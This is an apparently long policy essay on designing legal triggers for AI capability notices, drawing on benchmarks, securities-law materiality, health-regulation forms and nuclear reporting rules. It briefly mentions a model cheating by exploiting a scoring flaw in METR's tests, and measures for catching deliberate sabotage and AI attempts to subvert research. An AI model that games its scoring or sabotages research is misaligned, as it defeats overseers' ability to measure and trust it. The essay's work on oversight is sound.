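The rules for scoring can matter even more. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. If OpenAI's last notified horizon had been ten hours, the same model would have achieved no doubling, almost three or almost five. A law that used time horizons would have to say in advance how to count attempts that involve cheating. Treating them as failures gives the better measure of what the model can do without cheating, but a high rate of cheating could hide a large gain in skill,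 so the company should report the other estimates as well.

### Test set-ups and saturation

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that included OpenAI's own tools. If the law required a notice at 90 per cent, whether Astra needed one would depend on which software was used for the test.

To measure a gain, the company should test the old and new models with the same software, so that a change in tools doesn't look like a change in the model. To find out whether a model has reached a dangerous level, it should use the best tools available, because its staff or someone who stole the model could do the same. The company should also retest an old model after a major improvement in tools, since the combination may warrant a notice even though the weights have not changed.

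Astra's higher score leaves almost no room for a later model to score higher. A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure gains. Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Chan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 had already saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations.

The curve Epoch uses shows why this happens. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.3, a model's expected score rises from 50 to 82 per cent when its ECI goes from 150 to 155, but only from 98.9 to 99.8 per cent when its ECI goes from 165 to 170. On a test of 200 questions, the second increase is fewer than two more correct answers, which a couple of errors in the answer key could hide.

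Testers can delay saturation by including questions of very different difficulty. But as the essay *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a test of fixed length then has few questions at each level, so its results are noisier. Adding more questions would reduce the noise. For a legal trigger, it makes sense to concentrate them around the level at which officials would want to be notified.

Changing the test also creates difficulties. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that publishes a rival index, updated its index in September, it corrected errors in one test's answer key and reset the scale of two others. Astra scored four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on that index. Those points are not ECI points, so "five points" is undefined unless the law names the index.

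When a regulator replaces a test, it should have companies run the old and new versions on the same models, so that nobody mistakes a change of test for a change in ability. If a model reaches the test's ceiling before the regulator has a replacement, that result should itself trigger a notice. Otherwise, the company could keep improving the model without any test detecting it.

### Danger thresholds in specific fields

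A danger threshold is the point at which a model gains a specific ability harmful enough to need stronger safeguards. Twelve AI companies had published safety policies by December 2025, and nine of them included such thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The thresholds most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A notice could be due whenever a model first reached the next threshold in any of these fields.

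This would catch the gains that a general index dilutes, and officials would know which specialists should read each notice.

But most thresholds depend on judgement. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. Microsoft defines its four risk levels in words to keep some flexibility. xAI and the start-up Magic rely more heavily on benchmark scores.

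The thresholds for AI research differ just as much. Anthropic's, as quoted by Chan and colleagues, is met when AI compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. OpenAI's "High" level is equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Larkfield's model could meet OpenAI's definition without coming close to Anthropic's. If each company used its own thresholds, officials might receive a notice from one developer and none from another with a stronger model.

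Wide gaps between thresholds are another weakness. The next level after OpenAI's "High" is "Critical", which for biology includes helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. A developer could make a great deal of progress between the two without crossing a threshold. Companies could also run out of thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice deals with this by requiring signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

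A law could go further and set closely spaced tiers. In cybersecurity, it could require a notice each time a model completes another quarter of the steps in a fixed simulated attack. This would give officials some warning before a model first completes the whole simulation. A rise in Epoch's cyber index could be a second check, since that index includes many cyber benchmarks that the general one leaves out.

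Events outside the laboratory can later show whether a threshold was set at the right level. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. This increase is strong evidence that AI had changed the search for flaws, but it came two months after Anthropic announced the model. Such figures are therefore more useful for adjusting a threshold than for triggering a notification.

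### How much of the research AI is doing

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen ways to track the automation of AI research and its effects.

| Kind of evidence | What the company would measure |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; how AI compares with people and mixed teams; whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; misaligned behaviour; gains in computing efficiency |
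| Staff surveys | Use of AI and perceived gains in productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
| Company records | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; uses of computing; computing's share of spending; which actions AI systems may take without approval |

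Computing's share of spending, which they call the capital share, is one of the easiest to calculate:

capital share = (computing costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending) × 100

The capital share should rise as AI takes over work from staff. But it also rises when chips become more expensive or the company pays for a larger training run. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff and everything else, which gives a capital share of 75 per cent. If it doubles its computing budget for one large run, the share rises to 86 per cent, even though its researchers work as before.

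ARI wants filings to include the share of research computing that goes to autonomous work, which is closer to what officials need to know. Chan and colleagues suggest watching for a rise in the computing used to run models inside the company, especially relative to the computing that serves customers. That comparison helps separate automation from ordinary growth.

This measure can still fall when AI agents do more work. For example, agents might use 20 of a company's 100 units of research computing. If the company finds a way to run them with a quarter of the computing and gives them twice as much work, they will use 10 units out of 90. Their share will have fallen from 20 to 11 per cent, even though the amount of automated work has doubled.

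The relationship between automation and progress is also uneven. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast as people, and the steps follow one another, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI works 100 times as fast as people, automating 90 per cent of the work makes research about nine times as fast, automating 95 per cent makes it about 17 times as fast, and automating all of it makes it 100 times as fast. Real research is less orderly, but the calculation illustrates Chan and colleagues' warning that a company could automate nearly everything and still depend on people for one task, such as setting the direction of research. Automating that task could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the share of work automated. The number of researchers may not fall beforehand either, because people can become more valuable while they are the remaining bottleneck.

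Many of the fourteen measures also lag, since they record automation that has already happened. Tests of AI on research tasks can give earlier warning, but it is hard to predict from them how much real work a company will automate. Companies may classify their work differently, and officials would have trouble checking figures that only the companies collect. A company that feared intervention might understate its automation. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations could corroborate the results or collect some of the data themselves.

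They recommend that governments build confidential systems for collecting some of these measures, possibly as industry-wide totals. Such totals would be useful for studying the trend but could hide a jump at one company, so a capability notice would need that company's own figures.

A law could instead use the pace of progress itself as a trigger:

pace ratio = recent gain per month ÷ gain per month in an earlier reference period

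It would require a notice when the ratio stayed at 2 or above. Unlike a measure of automation, the ratio would respond to faster progress whatever the cause. In a later paper on a possible intelligence explosion, a different group also led by Chan suggests that governments look for its onset by tracking both the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of progress, for example through gains in algorithmic efficiency.

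A trigger that requires a sustained increase in pace is slow to confirm. Doubling the usual pace would add only about 3.5 ECI points to a quarter's gain, and if the measured gain has a standard deviation of two points, part of that increase could easily be error. After two quarters, the difference would be seven points, which would be much harder to attribute to error. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so even eleven weeks of work with internal data could not establish whether the company's pace had doubled. A pace ratio is worth including in every quarterly report, but it can't support a deadline of a few days.

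### Using several triggers together

A drafter could require a notice as soon as the ECI rises five points, the time horizon on research tasks doubles, or a model crosses a new tier in cybersecurity or biological weapons. Quarterly reports would cover computing use, the capital share and the pace of progress. Officials could use these reports to question a company that never filed a notice.

Larkfield's fivefold gain in April would count as a doubling of the time horizon, since the horizon would have more than doubled even if its true value were half the measured one. The ECI might not have shown the gain, because Larkfield's testers had run research assignments and might not yet have had results from four of Epoch's benchmarks.

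Each extra trigger also adds false alarms. If a company faced five triggers, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given quarter, it would have at least one false alarm in about 23 per cent of quarters, or roughly once a year. An agency could cope with that from a handful of developers. Lowering the thresholds to catch every useful gain would quickly increase the burden, and the company would still not have to report a new ability that none of the listed tests measured.

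## Could a legal standard work where numbers fail?

A legal standard can cover capability gains that no listed test measures, but it is too uncertain to support a four-day deadline by itself. It would work best as a backup to a numerical trigger, provided the law specified two things that the bills before Congress do not: which decisions a notice should inform and which earlier report a company must compare the gain with.

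### The costs of rules and standards

A rule, in the narrow legal sense, is a requirement that leaves little to judgment, such as giving notice of every five-point rise in the ECI. A standard uses a general description, such as "material improvement", and someone must decide whether each case fits it.

A rule gives a company more certainty than a standard does. An engineer can subtract two scores and know the same day whether a notice is due, even if the outcome is arbitrary, as it was when GPT-5.5 missed the threshold by 0.12 points. Under a standard, the company's lawyers would have to decide whether a gain of 4.88 points was important, and they might not get a firm answer until a court ruled years later.

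Companies can evade both a numerical rule and a legal standard. Under the five-point rule, a developer could stop tuning at 4.9 points or delay the benchmark that would put it over the threshold. Those tactics don't help under a standard, but the developer can hire an expert to call the gain ordinary, and the regulator then has to show that this judgement was unreasonable.

Rules also go out of date faster than standards. GPT-5 may already have fallen below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which will stay the same until a legislature or agency changes it. The term "material improvement" will still make sense in 2030, although its meaning may shift. If models improve fivefold every year, companies may come to regard a fivefold gain as routine and stop reporting it.

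### Materiality in securities law

American securities law has used a standard of this kind for decades. Companies may not mislead investors about material facts, and the usual definition of "material" comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). In 1969, National Industries owned 34 per cent of TSC and wanted to acquire its assets. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a document recommending the deal. It left out the fact that National's president chaired TSC's board, and a shareholder sued.

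The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard too low, because managers who feared lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivial information. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available, but it doesn't have to be enough to change the vote.

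Under that test, the omission about the chairman was not clearly material, because the document had already disclosed National's 34 per cent stake and its five nominees on a board of ten. The document also led shareholders to expect 22 per cent more than the market value of their common shares, while the companies later defended a figure of 14 per cent. The Court left it to a trial to decide whether that difference was material. It ruled more than six years after the shareholders received the document.

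In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court considered merger talks that might not have led to a merger. Basic began talks with Combustion Engineering in 1976 and publicly denied them three times before the companies agreed to merge in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. Basic wanted a clear rule that merger talks became material only once the two sides had agreed on price and structure.

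The Court accepted that such a rule would be easier to follow, but held that any rule that makes one fact decisive will always cover too much or too little. Instead, it weighed the probability of the merger against its magnitude. A takeover is the most important event that can happen to a small company, so early talks can be material even though most of them fail.

Neither case set a deadline. The *Basic* opinion dealt only with whether the company's statements were accurate and complete, and expressly did not address when the company had to make them. A law on capability notices could borrow the test, but it would have to add a duty to report and a deadline.

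### Weighing an uncertain test result

The test in *Basic* suits AI because developers often get a striking result before they know whether it is real. Suppose Larkfield's staff thought, before Monday's test, that there was a 10 per cent chance that the new model could do a week's research unaided. If it can, it passes a test assignment 80 per cent of the time. If it can't, it still passes 10 per cent of the time because of a leaked answer or a scoring fault. After one pass, the probability that the ability is real is

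(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 47 per cent

After a second pass, on an unrelated assignment, it is 88 per cent.

Suppose a real gain would bring Larkfield's next model forward by 20 weeks. Multiplying that magnitude by the probability that the gain is real gives an expected saving of about 9 weeks based on the first pass and 18 based on the second. A small tuning improvement that is certain to save two weeks counts for much less than either. A law that required notice only when a gain was more likely than not would not apply until the second pass, whereas weighing probability against magnitude favours notice after the first.

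The multiplication is only an illustration. The Court set no score at which a fact becomes material, and it cited an advisory committee's warning that no numerical formula can capture materiality.

Magnitude is also harder to weigh in AI than in mergers. The value of the two companies limits how much a merger can matter. But if a test result suggests a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model could help someone kill a million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, and by that measure almost any weak clue becomes material. A law would therefore need to set a minimum probability for requiring a notice, perhaps one in ten for research ability and lower for weapons. Weaker clues could go in the quarterly report.

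The kinds of evidence the Court suggested for judging whether a merger was probable also suit AI capability gains. It mentioned board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and negotiations between the companies' leaders. At Larkfield, the equivalents would be a briefing to the board, an order limiting who can copy the weights, or a decision to move computing power to the new model. If executives took those steps on Tuesday, they could hardly claim on Friday that they had thought the result unimportant. An investigator could check the dates of those steps without repeating the test.

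### Who replaces the reasonable investor?

Courts can imagine a reasonable investor fairly easily because investors share an interest in the value of their shares. Officials have more varied concerns. A cybersecurity agency might care greatly about a gain that a biosecurity agency would ignore, and there is no share price to show afterwards how important the gain was.

A law could solve part of this problem by naming the decisions a notice is meant to inform. A gain would then be material if there were a substantial likelihood that a reasonable official would consider it important in deciding whether to test the model, ask for stronger security or warn another agency. Larkfield's April result would qualify because most officials responsible for AI would want to test the model.

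The "total mix" would then consist mainly of what the company had already reported, which would give the standard the baseline that Moran's bill lacks. If Larkfield had predicted in its last quarterly report that its next model would manage four days' work, a result of five days would add little to the mix. Companies would therefore have a reason to make their quarterly reports full and candid. Officials would also know about other developers' confidential notices, but Larkfield wouldn't, so the law should require each company to compare a gain only with its own reports.

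The investor standard can't work unchanged, because it depends on the size of the company, which doesn't affect how dangerous a model is. The test in *Basic* considers an event's magnitude in light of all the company's activity, so the same model could be material to a start-up and minor to Alphabet. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, collected 7,856 filings on AI that companies had made on Form 8-K, the form on which ARI's four-day filings are modelled. Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet together accounted for less than 1 per cent of them. A test relative to company size would produce this pattern, though size may not be the whole reason.

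Another principle from *TSC* does fit AI. The Court wanted doubts about importance resolved in favour of the people the law protects, partly because management controls what goes into the proxy statement. Developers have even more control over what officials know about an unreleased model.

### Five disputes about the proposed wording

ARI's blueprint does not define the "material shift" that would trigger its four-day filing. A table in the blueprint calls this a "material change" and describes the contents of the filing as automation "gains". Suppose AI agents continue to use 30 per cent of Larkfield's research computing, but the share of their output that people check falls from 50 to 5 per cent. One lawyer would advise against filing because the agents are doing no more work than before. Another would argue that unchecked work is more automated than checked work, and that ARI judges oversight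 partly by whether people can step in before the company uses an output. ARI leaves the measurement details to the regulator, which could settle the point by counting a large fall in human review as a material shift.

One category in Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act contains three disputed phrases. In the version before the U.S. House of Representatives, the category applies only if the developer has evidence that a model can "materially accelerate or automate" work on advanced AI, including evaluation. Suppose a model takes over the grading of experiments from a team of ten, but the grades arrive no sooner. It has automated a substantial piece of evaluation, so a cautious lawyer would report it. A colleague could reply that nobody will develop an advanced system any earlier as a result, so the change is not material. Removing the words "or automate" would settle this case, but developers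 would then not have to report automation that speeds up research only later.

The model must also have shown its ability "when unprompted". The dispute over Larkfield's assigned research project is one problem with this phrase, and less formal work causes another. Suppose an engineer asks a model to repair a slow data-loading program. While doing so, the model notices a flaw in the training method, redesigns it and cuts the cost of training by a fifth. The redesign looks unprompted because nobody asked for it, but the model was following an instruction throughout and could equally be described as doing a thorough job. The simplest repair is to delete the phrase, because an ability to speed up AI research matters to officials whether or not anyone requested the work.

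Finally, the developer must know or reasonably believe that the development "could have serious implications" for national security or public safety. The bill's cyber and weapons categories refer to serious risks, but implications can also be beneficial. If Larkfield finds a way to train models at half the cost and thinks this will strengthen America's lead over China, that is plainly a serious implication for national security. A lawyer would argue from the bill's title that Congress wanted to hear about dangers. The condition also depends on what the company believes, so a company that never considered the implications might not have to report. A duty to assess them within two days of a major result would close that gap.

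The FRONTIER Act's phrase "substantial modification" has a different weakness. Like the similar duty in SB 53, it depends on how a company deploys a model. It covers only changes that require a catastrophic risk assessment. Yet the text before the U.S. House also uses the phrase for further training when it explains how to count a model's computing.

Suppose Larkfield has sold access to a model for months and then lets it use ten times as much computing on each question. The weights and features stay the same, but the model can now complete three-day assignments instead of one-day ones. This could count as a significant change in how Larkfield deploys the model, or as the same service with more computing. The Under Secretary would have to issue criteria within 180 days of enactment, and those criteria could address such cases. But they could not easily extend to Larkfield's April model, which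 the company has not offered to anyone.

### Combining numbers with judgement

The simplest mixed design pairs a number with a general clause. Companies would have to give notice whenever the ECI rose five points, and also after any other material gain. The number would settle most cases within a day. The clause would cover abilities that no listed test measures and remove the benefit of stopping at 4.9 points. The law would have to state that a gain below five points can still be material, or companies would treat the number as a safe harbour.

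A lower threshold could require a company to decide whether to file a notice, rather than to file one automatically. The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) suggests a similar approach to investor disclosures, in which an unusual change in a company's internal measures, such as the rate of harmful outputs, would prompt staff to consider whether to file. For the ECI, a three-point rise could require a written review within two days. OpenAI's releases since GPT-4 would have led to nine reviews and six notices. The reviews would also give investigators a record to examine if the company wrongly withheld a notice.

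Lists of examples help companies apply a general clause. Public companies seem to need this help with AI, since the Social Science Research Council found that most filings on AI's effects used a voluntary catch-all category. But the Secretary of Commerce must make a rule to add to the list in Moran's bill, and until that happens a company that finds a dangerous ability outside the list has no duty to report it. A true general clause would apply from the first day. A law could also turn its examples into a short set of questions, as the World Health Organization does for disease outbreaks.

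Another option is to have each developer set thresholds in its own safety framework before it sees the results. This uses the developer's knowledge of its own tests and turns a vague standard into a precise commitment. But the developer might choose a lenient threshold or change it later. The FRONTIER Act would let a large developer change its framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days afterwards. Larkfield could notice promising early results in March, raise its threshold for automated research from a week's work to a month's, and explain the change in April. The threshold in force when a model's training began should therefore apply to that model throughout. ARI's plan instead prevents the regulator's minimum standards from reducing the margin of safety from one cycle to the next.

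An agency could keep the numbers current by revising its rules, but revision takes time. Changes to the FRONTIER Act's coverage thresholds could not take effect until at least 180 days after publication. At METR's 89-day doubling time, the best models' time horizon would quadruple during that wait. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's federal blueprint, adds that an agency must invite public comment and give reasons before it changes a binding rule, and that the most technically capable companies will constantly try to influence the agency. Guidance is quicker to issue but binds companies less. The statute could therefore fix the general clause permanently and let the agency update only the edition of the index, the numbers and the examples.

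### How high should the bar be?

Strauss and colleagues argue that the bar for what counts as important matters more than how often companies report. They were responding to President Trump's proposal that public companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. They agree with Sarah Williamson of FCLT Global, a nonprofit that promotes long-term investment, that companies should treat more facts as material.

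The argument is only partly right for capability notices, where the bar and the timing depend on each other. If a gain falls below the bar for a notice, officials still learn of it from the next quarterly report, so the bar determines how long they wait. A notice due in four days needs a higher bar than a quarterly report, which can include many small gains because the company has weeks to prepare it.

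Strauss and colleagues' own trigger would also come too late. They reject "arbitrary technical thresholds" and would require a filing when AI has consequential effects on a company's operations, customers or finances. Larkfield's model had no such effects in April. Their plan also relies on public-company reporting, and when they wrote in October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were both private.

Their case for a lower bar is stronger. The Supreme Court worried that ordinary shareholders would face an avalanche of trivial information, but a specialist agency can question the few companies that file. If each frontier release prompted one notice, five developers would send about 37 a year. At three times that rate, the agency would receive about two a week, which a small team could read.

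Moran's bill probably sets too low a threshold even for such a team. Its cyber category covers capabilities that "could" materially enable attacks on a scale that "could" pose serious risks, which is close to the "might" that the Court rejected in *TSC*. Almost every strong programming model would fall into this category, so a developer might file a report with every release and leave officials to work out which gains were unusual.

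Khan's main objection is that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. She argues that a duty to monitor something the field can't define cannot bind anyone until a measurement exists. She notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

This is a serious problem for ARI's "material shift", because a company can't tell whether automation has shifted without measuring it. It is less serious for a duty to report striking results. Larkfield doesn't need an agreed measure of recursive self-improvement to tell officials that a model has done a week's research unaided. A regulator could also make a strong case against a company that concealed such a result while its executives reorganised research around the model, though it would struggle to penalise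 one that had misjudged a modest gain.

Khan considers transparency reports the easiest part of OpenAI's blueprint to put into practice, because companies and state laws already provide templates. An agency could start capability notices in a similar way, with a one-page form and a published set of invented cases marked "report" or "don't report". Real cases would be riskier to publish, because there are so few developers that readers could often guess which company was involved.

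## How have short reporting deadlines worked in other industries?

Short deadlines have worked best where people can report an event before they know how important it is, then correct or withdraw the report later. This produces many reports of events that turn out not to matter. The best evidence comes from public health. In one test on past outbreaks, the form governments use flagged 44 of the 46 that proved to be of international concern, along with 80 that did not.

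The rules differ in when the clock starts as well as in how long it runs.

| Regime | First deadline | When the clock starts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Form 8-K | Four business days | The event or, for a cyberattack, the company's decision that it is material | Amended filing |
| International Health Regulations | 48 hours to assess, then 24 hours to notify | A report of an urgent event; the end of the assessment | Further details as officials learn them |
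| US nuclear power plants | One, four or eight hours | The event or its discovery | Written report within 60 days for many events |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 72 hours | Awareness of a breach | Missing information in stages |
| EU NIS2 directive | 24 hours | Awareness of a significant incident | Fuller report at 72 hours; final report a month later |
| US cyber incident law (CIRCIA) | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred; the payment | Supplementary reports |

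### Four business days in finance

American public companies have up to four business days to tell investors about significant events, such as a merger agreement or the departure of a chief executive, on Form 8-K. During that time, insiders can know about the event while most investors do not. Cohen, Jackson and Mitts (2015), in *The 8-K Trading Gap*, studied how insiders traded during those days. Their data covered more than 15,000 filings and almost 43,000 insider transactions between 2004 and 2014, according to Posner (2015).

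The insiders' trades earned an average of 42 basis points (0.42 per cent) more than expected, Mondaq's *New Study Released on the 8-K Trading Gap* reports. For unusual trades, such as buying their own company's shares on the open market, the figure rose to 163 basis points, or an extra $1,630 within days on a $100,000 purchase. Columbia Law School's *Public Company Insiders Regularly Profit by Trading on Information* notes that the study did not consider whether any of the trades were illegal. Jackson later became a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and at a hearing in 2019 he asked for legislation to close the gap, according to Mondaq's *Bills Introduced to Address 8-K Trading Gap*.

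Insider trading would be a bigger problem with capability notices than with 8-Ks. Between Monday's test and Friday's notice, a Larkfield employee could buy shares in the company's chip supplier. Publishing an 8-K ends an insider's advantage, but a capability notice is confidential, so the employee would keep the advantage after Friday and the officials who read the notice would gain it too. A shorter deadline wouldn't fix this. The law would need to restrict trading by both groups until the company announced the model.

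The law firm Friedman Kaplan describes another weakness in *8-K Gap*. An executive who knows that an agreement is certain to be signed could delay the signature, which would also delay the start of the four days. Any deadline that runs from a formal step is open to the same tactic.

Since December 2023, the SEC has required companies to disclose a cyberattack under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material, according to Troutman's *Director of Division of Corporation Finance Issues Guidance* (2024). Companies must make that decision without unreasonable delay, but the SEC does not set a number of days for it. A company could therefore spend several weeks investigating an attack and still file on time.

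Some companies filed earlier than the SEC wanted. In January 2024, Microsoft discovered that hackers had got into its employees' email accounts. It filed under Item 1.05 about a week later, but said it had not yet determined whether the attack was likely to have a material effect on its finances. An investor who saw only the heading, "Material Cybersecurity Incidents", could easily have concluded that Microsoft had already judged the attack to be material.

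In May 2024, Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division responsible for company filings, asked companies to stop doing this. He wanted them to use Item 8.01, a general category for other events, if they chose to disclose an attack that was immaterial or that they were still assessing. Otherwise, he argued, investors might be unable to tell which attacks mattered. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Corporation Finance Chief Addresses Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2024) reproduces his reasoning. Paul, Weiss' *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Reporting Requirements for Cyber Incidents* notes that he also said voluntary disclosure was valuable and that he did not want to discourage it. The statement was not legally binding, according to Goodwin (2024).

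The episode is encouraging for capability notices. Some companies came forward even though they had a legal reason to wait, probably partly because they feared being accused of delay. The SEC's remedy was also simple, since it kept the early reports and gave them a different label. A capability notice could do the same with one box marked "confirmed" and another marked "still under review".

In two steps during the 2000s, the SEC cut the largest companies' deadline for filing annual reports from 90 days to 60 without shortening the reports. In *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017) associated the change with less reliable earnings figures. An annual report contains a full set of audited accounts, so it is only loosely comparable to a one-page notice, but the comparison suggests that a law with a four-day deadline should ask for very little in the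 first notice.

### Four questions about an outbreak

Disease outbreaks are a closer parallel to capability gains. Health officials often have to decide whether a handful of cases could become an international emergency before anyone knows.

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country. Each country has an office, called a national focal point, that deals with the World Health Organization (WHO). Officials have 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event and then 24 hours to notify WHO if it meets the criteria, as the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* explains. The criteria are in Annex 2 of the Regulations, a one-page form with four questions:

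- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A country must notify WHO if it answers yes to at least two of the questions. If it answers yes to fewer, WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* instructs it to reassess when more information becomes available. Countries can skip the questions for four diseases, which they must always report: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype.

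In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested whether different officials would give the same answers by sending ten invented events to the focal points of 193 countries. Between November 2009 and January 2010, 142 replied. Seven public health experts judged the events separately, and an answer counted as correct if at least five of the seven agreed on it. The experts judged five events reportable and four not reportable. They could not agree on the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which mainly affects animals.

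The focal points were good at recognising the five reportable events, and typically 82 per cent of them agreed with the experts. On the four events that did not need reporting, only about half agreed with the experts, so the answer depended largely on the country. The disputed events included a moderate rise in dengue fever and the local appearance of a bacterium that resisted every antibiotic. Most respondents accepted that the bacterium's appearance was serious but disagreed about whether it was unexpected. Either answer was defensible, because antibiotic resistance had been growing for years. Of the four questions respondents had to answer about each event, the third, on international spread, caused the most disagreement.

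One of the ten events was a case of wild polio, which is on the automatic list, yet at least 9 per cent of focal points did not say that it needed reporting.

Almost two-thirds of respondents also broke the form's rule that two yeses require a report at least once, usually by deciding not to report an event that met it. This improved their answers. If they had followed the rule strictly, the typical focal point would have wrongly reported three of the four unimportant events instead of two, and would not have caught significantly more of the important ones. Copying that flexibility in a law on capability notices would be risky, because a health official has some reason to want WHO's help, whereas a developer might use it to leave things out for commercial reasons.

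Haustein and colleagues measured agreement on ten invented events. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, tested whether the form predicts which events will prove important. One investigator applied it to 175 past outbreaks and other disease events, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, which had been of international concern.

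| | Of international concern | Not of international concern |
|---|---|---|
| Form required a report | 44 | 80 |
| Form did not require a report | 2 | 49 |

The form therefore caught 96 per cent of the events that mattered, but correctly dismissed only 38 per cent of the rest. The investigator's answers to the four questions matched the experts' later verdict 96 per cent of the time for travel and trade restrictions, 81 per cent for international spread, 58 per cent for unusualness, and just under 50 per cent for seriousness, about the same as chance.

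Real officials would probably raise fewer false alarms, because they would not fill in the form for obviously minor events. The judgement also came from a single investigator, who may have been overcautious. Edelstein and colleagues still thought the balance was right, since missing a dangerous outbreak is far worse than reading an unnecessary report. They warned that the balance would change if countries began sending many more reports.

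The same error rates would be manageable for AI. At the pace of 2026, five developers would release about 37 frontier models a year. If five of those were major improvements, and a capability form performed as well as Annex 2 did on past outbreaks, the agency would receive about 25 notices a year. These would usually cover all five major improvements. The other 20 would be unnecessary notices about ordinary improvements, arriving about once every two and a half weeks.

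So far, WHO has received too few early reports. Haustein and colleagues cite an audit which found that focal points, the national offices responsible for reporting to WHO, were not yet a major source of early information. The United States had 24 events posted on WHO's secure website between 2007 and the end of 2011, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*. Half were linked to influenza, and the others included an oil spill and contaminated heparin, a blood-thinning drug. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 13 per cent of respondents said they had never notified WHO of a potential emergency, but only 5 per cent said they had decided against notifying. One of them gave "maybe fear of its impact" as the reason, and another said that officials had used the assessment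 form too late.

The form itself, then, seems to work reasonably well. The weak points come before anyone uses it, because a country has to detect the outbreak and its government has to be willing to tell others. A better-worded trigger for capability notices would not solve either problem.

### One, four or eight hours at a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used very short reporting deadlines for more than forty years. In 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island, it ordered reactor operators to report twelve types of significant event within an hour. It has since relaxed the rule several times. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) set the present deadlines according to how soon the agency would need to act.

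Operators still have one hour to report a declared emergency, or any departure from their licence conditions that they make to protect the public. Such departures are reported on average once per reactor every 200 years. Operators have four hours to report events such as an automatic reactor shutdown, and eight for less urgent problems, including damage to an important safety barrier or a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working. They telephone the NRC's operations centre, which normally publishes the report by the next working day.

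Reporting by nuclear reactors does not generate much paperwork. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* estimates that each reactor sends 2.3 non-emergency notices a year. With about 94 reactors in operation, the agency receives roughly four a week.

Operators can withdraw a notice that turns out to be unnecessary. On 19 April 2018, an early analysis at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee suggested that the plant's limits on gas in its emergency cooling pipes might be too lax. Gas can interfere with the pumps that would cool the reactor in an accident. Nothing had failed, but the operator reported the possible error, adopted stricter limits and began checking the pipes more often. It withdrew the notice 47 days later, according to an event report published by the NRC (2018). If the eight-hour deadline had run only from when the operator was sure, the NRC would never have heard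 about the possible error. That would have been harmless in this case, but could be dangerous in another.

The NRC's analysis suggests that withdrawn notices are a minor nuisance, although it gives no figure for how often operators withdraw them. The NRC states that withdrawals have become less common in all the categories it wanted to abolish, and it expects operators to improve further with experience. It also considered giving operators longer to report. Some would have used the extra time to establish that no report was necessary, but the NRC expected the savings to be marginal.

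The NRC worries more about notices that are accurate but unnecessary. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned for an end to all non-emergency notices. NRC staff replied that dropping some of them could unacceptably reduce the agency's awareness of significant events. By June 2024 the staff had settled on abolishing six kinds, as Furstenau (2024) told the commissioners in *Proposed Rule*. These included the three most common: loss of emergency communications or monitoring equipment, events that prompt a press release or a call to another agency, and the activation of certain safety systems. At the average rates since 2000, the six kinds account for about 70 per cent of all non-emergency notices, so most of the notices the NRC had been receiving were of kinds its staff did not think it needed urgently.

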